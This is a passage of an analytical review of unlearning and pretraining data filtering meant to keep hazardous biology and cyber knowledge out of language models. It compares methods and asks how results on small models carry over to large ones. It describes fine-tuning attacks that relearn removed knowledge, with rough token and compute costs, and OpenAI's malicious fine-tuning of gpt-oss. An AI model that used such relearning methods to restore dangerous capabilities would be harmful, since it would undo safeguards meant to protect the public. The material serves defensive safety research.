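Leakage is 1 with ordinary filtering, because every missed token counts in full. In one run, masking missed 144 million Spanish tokens, but the model ended up knowing only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At 64 million, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as the labels missed no more than 40% of the Spanish.

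This is the opposite of the usual worry that larger models learn more from the few examples a filter misses. But the evidence comes from tiny models and a subject that is easy to separate, since English and Spanish share few words. The researchers also gave every model the same number of reserved units, so the reserved share shrank as the models grew. It is unclear how many reserved units a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need.

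The fine-tuning test used the largest model in the study, which had 254 million parameters. It was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The attacker fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
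| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the ordinary model's pretraining tokens, or roughly 137 million. To restore the masked model, the attacker needed about two-thirds that many biology tokens, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. Restoring the RMU model took 13 million, about a tenth of the pretraining amount.

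The comparison is slightly uneven because the masked model was a little worse at everything. It needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on general subjects, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss, the two fine-tuning curves converged in the later stages. Masking therefore seems about as durable as careful filtering, and it helps most when labels are poor.

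### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can also use pretraining to make ordinary unlearning last. In distillation, a new model, the student, trains to match the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject only superficially, its weights still hold the facts but its outputs no longer reveal them. A student that starts with random weights learns only from those outputs, so it should gain the teacher's general abilities without the hidden facts. Rathi and Radford credit Lee and colleagues (2025) with showing that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data.

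Distilling an unlearned model into a newly initialized student comes close to removing the hazardous knowledge rather than only suppressing it, and the developer does not need to label every document in the training set. But Sondej and colleagues estimate that distillation takes roughly as much compute as pretraining. Developers can use less compute by adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and using that as the student, which preserves some of the original training. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also increases the amount of training the student needs.

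Distillation works only if the teacher's outputs don't contain the hazardous knowledge. Testing the teacher with questions alone can miss knowledge that still appears when it continues a document, as happened in the invented-biographies experiment, and a student trained on those continuations would learn it. The gap between the question and continuation tests widened with model size, so a larger teacher may need more thorough suppression before distillation.

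### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest of these pretraining experiments on a language model and the only one that used proxies for biological weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 6.9B models on biology text related to the threat for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted recovery of the filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford summarise the result as about ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training.

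*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that one of its classifiers caught 98% of the hazardous documents in testing, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it removed over 8% of the training data without hurting general performance, which suggests that losing a good deal of harmless text matters little when a developer has plenty of data.

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, co-author Stephen Casper says that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports a narrower claim, about training of a certain length on a certain kind of text. The attack was also inexpensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 6.9B-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At typical efficiency, that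 is roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent. An attacker could easily afford ten times as much computation, though finding ten times as much relevant text would be harder.

### Models that are cheap to reteach

Evidence from biological AI models, which train on protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, shows what a larger budget might achieve. Their developers often remove viral sequences from the training data before publishing the weights. Maiwald, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues (2025) describe such filtering as the de facto safeguard for genome models.

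Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on the ESM-2 family of protein models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral protein sequences, predicting the effect of mutations in these proteins and predicting which distant parts of them touch. Performance on other proteins largely held up. The decline was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans and grew with model size, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's results on medicine.

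Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families restored the performance lost to filtering. The cost rose with model size, but even at 3B parameters it was only about $80 of H100 time. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" in its summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights.

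The result does not show that the filtered models had kept any knowledge of viruses, because a model can lack a subject completely and still learn it with little training. Removal guarantees only that an attacker has to teach the subject from scratch. That seems to be easy for viral proteins, perhaps because a model that understands proteins in general needs little more than examples of the missing families. If the same is true of a language model that knows general biology well, filtering would give less protection than the word "removal" suggests.

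The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is therefore smaller than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at an attack that probably cost less than $80, and their attacker needed the model to answer exam questions, which may take broader knowledge than predicting a protein sequence. It is unknown whether their filtered models would have recovered with several times more text. Access to data matters as much as money, and Maiwald and colleagues limit their conclusion to attackers who have relevant sequences.

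OpenAI ran the strongest attack on a much larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the company's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges by writing and running code.

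The attacked model remained less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, but the biology version may have been marginally more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b, the version with about 120 billion parameters, did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field. The model is the largest in any of these experiments, and the attackers had better tools than most outsiders would.

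The study is often relevant to arguments about filtering because OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, but it cannot show whether filtering kept the model below the threshold. OpenAI did not publish an unfiltered version of the same size to attack in the same way. The model might have fallen short because it lacked the knowledge, or because no model of its general ability could have reached the threshold.

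METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, externally reviewed the fine-tuning method. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to find and use information, so it could look up facts that filtering or unlearning had removed from its weights. Most of the unlearning studies instead fine-tune a model on text and then test its recall without tools. None of the editing methods has been tested against an attack like Wallace's, even on the models of 8 to 16 billion parameters where they did best.

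## What a test on a small model can show about a large one

A developer about to publish the weights of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to rely mostly on tests of models with 1 to 8 billion. When researchers report that unlearning worked on a small model, they may mean any of three things, and each may transfer differently to a large one:

1. The model's scores on hazardous questions drop while its general ability holds.
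2. The knowledge has left the weights.
3. Relearning stays expensive for an attacker who has the weights.

### Scores, weights and relearning cost

There is evidence that unlearning lowers scores in the largest models. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material from Llama-3-70B. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, averaged over three runs, while MMLU accuracy went from 75.2% to 75.0%. The model lost 91% of its margin above chance on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 79% to 84% for RMU on Li and colleagues' three smaller models.

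Their method, PINT, works on the final layer's activations, from which the model predicts the next token. It uses a statistic called HSIC, which is zero when the activations reveal nothing about the token that follows. Training lowers HSIC on the forget set and keeps the activations on the retain set close to the original model's. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

share of forget-set tokens predicted correctly − share expected from guessing ≤ C × √HSIC

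where C depends on the model and is small when similar activations lead to the same prediction. They calculated this bound for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it closely followed how much of the text each model could still predict.

The bound limits what the model outputs, so it supports the claim that the facts are suppressed but does not show that they were removed. Earlier layers could still hold them. To test for this, Shkabrii and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the next token from each layer's activations, and it recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any other method. They ran this test on a 1B model that had learned TOFU's invented biographies, whereas their evidence on scores comes from a model 70 times as large.

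A drop in scores can also depend on the wording of the test. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten when given standard tests, but not when given different questions and strategic prompts.

Studies of whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights cover models only up to about 14 to 16 billion parameters, and most found that it does not. The invented-biographies study suggests that question-based tests miss more of the remaining knowledge in larger models.

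The amount of training needed to relearn the subject is the hardest of the three to establish, because measuring it requires a comparison model of the same size that never learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi come closest to a controlled study of how this amount changes with model size. They pretrained four sizes of one architecture on filtered text, then counted the medical tokens an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on medical articles down to that of an ordinary model of the same size. The table gives these counts in millions of tokens.

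| Model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The pretraining text grew about ninefold over this range, while the text needed to undo RMU fell slightly. The text needed to undo RMU therefore shrank about tenfold as a share of pretraining. Across all methods, undoing the unlearning in even the most durable model took only 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining.

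Glarou and Jaggi found that RMU was 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard to undo as filtering at every model size. This is compatible with the widening gap found by Rathi and Radford, who applied RMU to models that had learned medicine normally. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to filtered models, which had little medical knowledge left to hide.

A developer may not need all three claims to hold. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) suggests that data-protection law may demand real removal, whereas suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. For an open-weight model, however, the developer needs relearning to stay difficult, and that claim has the least evidence from large models.

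### What changes along with size

*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) is an example of how a size trend can appear without a controlled comparison. Its method unlearns only the 20% of tokens that seem to carry the most knowledge. It picks tokens whose predictions change most when the surrounding nouns are hidden, and gives some weight to tokens the model is unsure about. Wu and Zhou added this selection step to four existing methods on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B. One of the four was WGA, a version of gradient ascent that gives less weight to text the model has already forgotten.

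With WGA, selecting tokens improved the score on material the model should retain by 5.7% on Phi-1.5 and 19.0% on Qwen-3-8B. Wu and Zhou suggest that larger models may concentrate knowledge in fewer tokens, but they call the result "a qualitative trend rather than a controlled scaling study". Their full results justify that caution. The table shows the improvement from selecting tokens, calculated from their TOFU scores.

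| Method | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 45% | 51% | 46% |
| WGA | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| NPO | 23% | 40% | 30% |
| RMU | 14% | 46% | 45% |

With WGA, the improvement is the same at 1.3B and 7B, then triples at 8B. Since 7B and 8B models are nearly the same size, something other than size probably caused that jump. With gradient ascent, the improvement shows almost no trend with size, and with NPO and RMU it is largest at 7B.

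Several things changed along with size:

- **Model family.** The three models come from different companies and have different architectures.
- **Training data.** Phi-1.5 learned from synthetic text written to resemble textbooks, while the other two had much broader training data.
- **Starting knowledge.** Before unlearning, Llama scored 64.1% on WMDP biology and Qwen 75.9%. After RMU they scored 36.3% and 42.4%. Qwen looks worse by six points, but relative to the 25% expected from guessing, RMU suppressed 71% of Llama's score and 66% of Qwen's.
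- **Tuning of the method.** Wu and Zhou used one retain weight for every model and applied RMU at the same layers in Llama and Qwen.

The hazardous-knowledge part of the study covers an even narrower range of sizes, comparing only a 7B and an 8B model, because Phi-1.5 has no chat version suitable for the WMDP test. Wu and Zhou did not test relearning and list this as a limitation.

The best unlearning settings can differ between models of the same family. In *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, researchers tried Adaptive RMU on every group of three neighbouring layers. Layers 12 to 14 worked best in a 1B model and layers 24 to 26 in a 7B model, so reusing the small model's layers in the larger one would have given worse results.

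The attack also needs to be tuned for each model. If the attacker's learning rate suits one model size better than another, the model it suits less will seem more robust than it is. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this by giving the attacker the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest on each model.

Researchers who use a larger model only to confirm their main results usually change several of these factors at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested one method from each family on a larger model with a different architecture. They describe this as a "targeted architecture check" that does not cover every method.

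### How far the numbers have to stretch

Suppose researchers remove every one of these confounds and fit a clean trend to small models. Extending it to the largest models is still a long extrapolation. Rathi and Radford's biggest model has 1.8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion is about 556 times as large. If the number of tokens needed for relearning falls as N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters, then

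fall in relearning cost = 556^b

An exponent of 0.3 gives about a 7-fold fall, and 0.5 gives about a 24-fold fall. These exponents are illustrations, since Rathi and Radford's trend concerns shares of pretraining and nobody has measured b at this scale. Even an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the prediction by a factor of 1.9, and an error of 0.2 changes it by a factor of 3.5.

The estimate also depends on whether the attacker's text is measured as an amount or as a share of pretraining. If the same exponent of 0.3 applied to the share, and pretraining text grew in proportion to model size, the attacker would need about 83 times as much text for the larger model, not a seventh as much.

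Glarou and Jaggi's results for gradient ascent during pretraining show how unstable such exponents are. The relearning cost increased 1.2-fold from 113M to 224M parameters, 3.4-fold from 224M to 521M and 1.3-fold from 521M to 1.03B. Extrapolating from 1.03B to a trillion parameters predicts that the cost would grow about 7-fold at the first rate, about 20,000-fold at the second and about 17-fold at the third. The last step is also not quite comparable with the others, because they suppressed the largest model more gently. Glarou and Jaggi say that their results do not establish that the trend extends to bigger models or to hazardous knowledge.

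A fitted curve would also miss any change in behaviour beyond the sizes tested. If a sufficiently capable model can reconstruct a subject from general science, the amount of training needed to relearn it could fall much faster above some size, and tests on a 1B model would not show this.

### Whether failures transfer better than successes

Researchers often trust unlearning failures on small models more than successes. A claim that relearning remains difficult covers every attack, including untried ones, so a single successful attack refutes it. A reported success can prove wrong even at the same model size. For example, Łucki and colleagues undid the suppression that Li and colleagues had reported for RMU in a 7B model.

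There is also reason to expect failures to persist as models grow. An edit to three layers that leaves the facts intact in a small model would leave more layers untouched in a larger one, which probably knows the subject better and learns more from each fine-tuning example. A developer who sees RMU fail at 7B should therefore assume it will fail at 700B unless a test shows otherwise.

This argument holds only if removed knowledge is at least as easy to restore in larger models as in smaller ones, which is not always the case. In a 113M-parameter model, relearning after gradient ascent during pretraining took only three times as much training as relearning after filtering. In a 1.03B-parameter model, it took 20 times as much. A team that tested only the smaller model might have dismissed the method.

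Unlearning may also fail on a small model because of the method. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a 1B model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both RMU and PINT brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing. RMU also cut accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, even after a search over layers and settings, while PINT kept it at 97%. Someone who tested only RMU might have concluded that a 1B model cannot separate two facts about one person.

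When researchers attack an edited model, a failure in a small model is therefore better evidence about large models than a success. Failures in small models are weaker evidence about methods applied during pretraining and about damage to general ability, which is often worse in small models.

### Whether larger models keep topics more separate

The main reason to expect unlearning to work better in large models is that they have more capacity, so they may store different subjects in more distinct parts of the network. Unlearning one subject would then do less harm to others, and fine-tuning on harmless text would be less likely to restore the unlearned knowledge.

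Glarou and Jaggi's measurements partly support this. They compared how much suppressing medicine damaged medicine itself and biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, based on the probability each model gave to the correct answers to exam questions. With gradient ascent during pretraining, the damage to biology was 26% of the damage to medicine at 113M parameters, 17% at 224M, 15% at 521M and 14% at 1.03B. With RMU, it fell from 27% to 22% and then 20% over the first three sizes, but rose to 24% at the largest.

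They also suggest that larger models separate medicine from other subjects earlier in pretraining, which would make early suppression more selective. At 521M parameters, suppressing from the start made relearning about 85% as hard, measured relative to filtering, as suppressing from 60% of the way through. But the figure was 83% at 113M and 60% at 224M, so these three sizes show no clear trend.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, provides stronger evidence. Its method, GRAM, works much like selective gradient masking, but it adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each dangerous subject. The developer can keep or delete each group, so with four subjects one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

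Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes tests at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched data filtering at every size. As models grew, the gap between having a subject's neurons on and off widened, and the protection became relatively harder to get around. Leakage under selective gradient masking also fell with model size.

However, these methods force the separation during training. Their results show that larger models can keep subjects apart when trained to, but an ordinary model may store virology in many places that it also uses for harmless biology. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

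An experiment on existing models points in the other direction. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) tested unlearning of identities on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, which takes both images and text. Identities were harder to remove from the 13B version, which the paper attributes to larger models storing information more redundantly, but unlearning did less damage to that version's general abilities.

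Both explanations could be right. A large model might keep virology well separated from history and also store each virology fact in several places. Unlearning would then do little damage to other knowledge, so MMLU scores would stay high, but it would leave more copies of the facts for an attacker to recover. This would fit the studies in which larger models kept more general ability but also more of the target knowledge. If so, a high MMLU score after unlearning would be weak evidence that a large model had lost the hazardous knowledge.

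### What a controlled study would look like

In June 2026, Di Gennaro and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi's later study comes closest, but its largest model has 1.03 billion parameters, and it does not test RMU on models that had learned medicine normally.

A study that could support claims about large models would pretrain at least four sizes of one architecture on the same kind of text, perhaps 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each size would need an ordinary model and one trained without text on the target subject. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of model size, so the 32B pair would use about 94% of the total. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, all eight models would take about 11 times the computation of one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B models. A large developer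 or a government laboratory could run such a study, but most universities could not.

Larger models normally train on more text, so size and data would still vary together. Training some models of every size on the same amount of text would separate their effects. Measuring chance variation would also require several pretraining runs per size. Glarou and Jaggi repeated their fine-tuning attacks three times but pretrained each model once.

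They would then retune every unlearning method at each size, with the same search budget, and compare versions that do the same damage to general ability. If a report gives only one setting per method, the choice of setting can change which method looks best. Shkabrii and colleagues instead compared the full trade-off between forgetting and general ability, which took about 2,400 settings and 2,000 H100 hours on models of up to 7B. The compute needed would rise steeply at 32B.

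The researchers would test all three claims separately. Questions in several formats would measure the drop in scores, and the split-facts test would check for knowledge left in the weights. For relearning, they would retune the attack on each model and calculate

relative relearning cost = tokens the unlearned model needs / tokens the never-taught twin needs

A ratio near 1 at every model size would be good evidence of removal. A ratio that fell steadily from 0.5B to 32B parameters would suggest that unlearning becomes shallower as models grow. The ratio should be easier to extrapolate than the number of tokens, because improvements in learning from few examples affect both models. This design would shorten the extrapolation to a trillion parameters, but that is still 31 times the largest size it tests.

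### What large developers have published

No developer appears to have published a result in 2025 or 2026 on unlearning hazardous knowledge in a model above 70 billion parameters. The two results at 70B come from research papers. Shkabrii and colleagues at the University of Vienna changed the weights of Llama-3-70B, while *UCD* adjusted the outputs of Llama-2-70B without changing its weights.

Anthropic says companies currently limit dangerous uses with refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model or tested it at the scale of its largest ones, and it is not sure it ever will. For its open-weight model, OpenAI reused the pretraining filters it had built for GPT-4o, according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025).

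Developers may have tried unlearning on large models without publishing the results. One researcher told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons. Developers may also have found unlearning too weak or too damaging, in which case outsiders are missing the most useful evidence. A developer with several sizes of the same model family could run much of the controlled study on models it already has. It would lack only the matching models that were never taught the hazardous knowledge.
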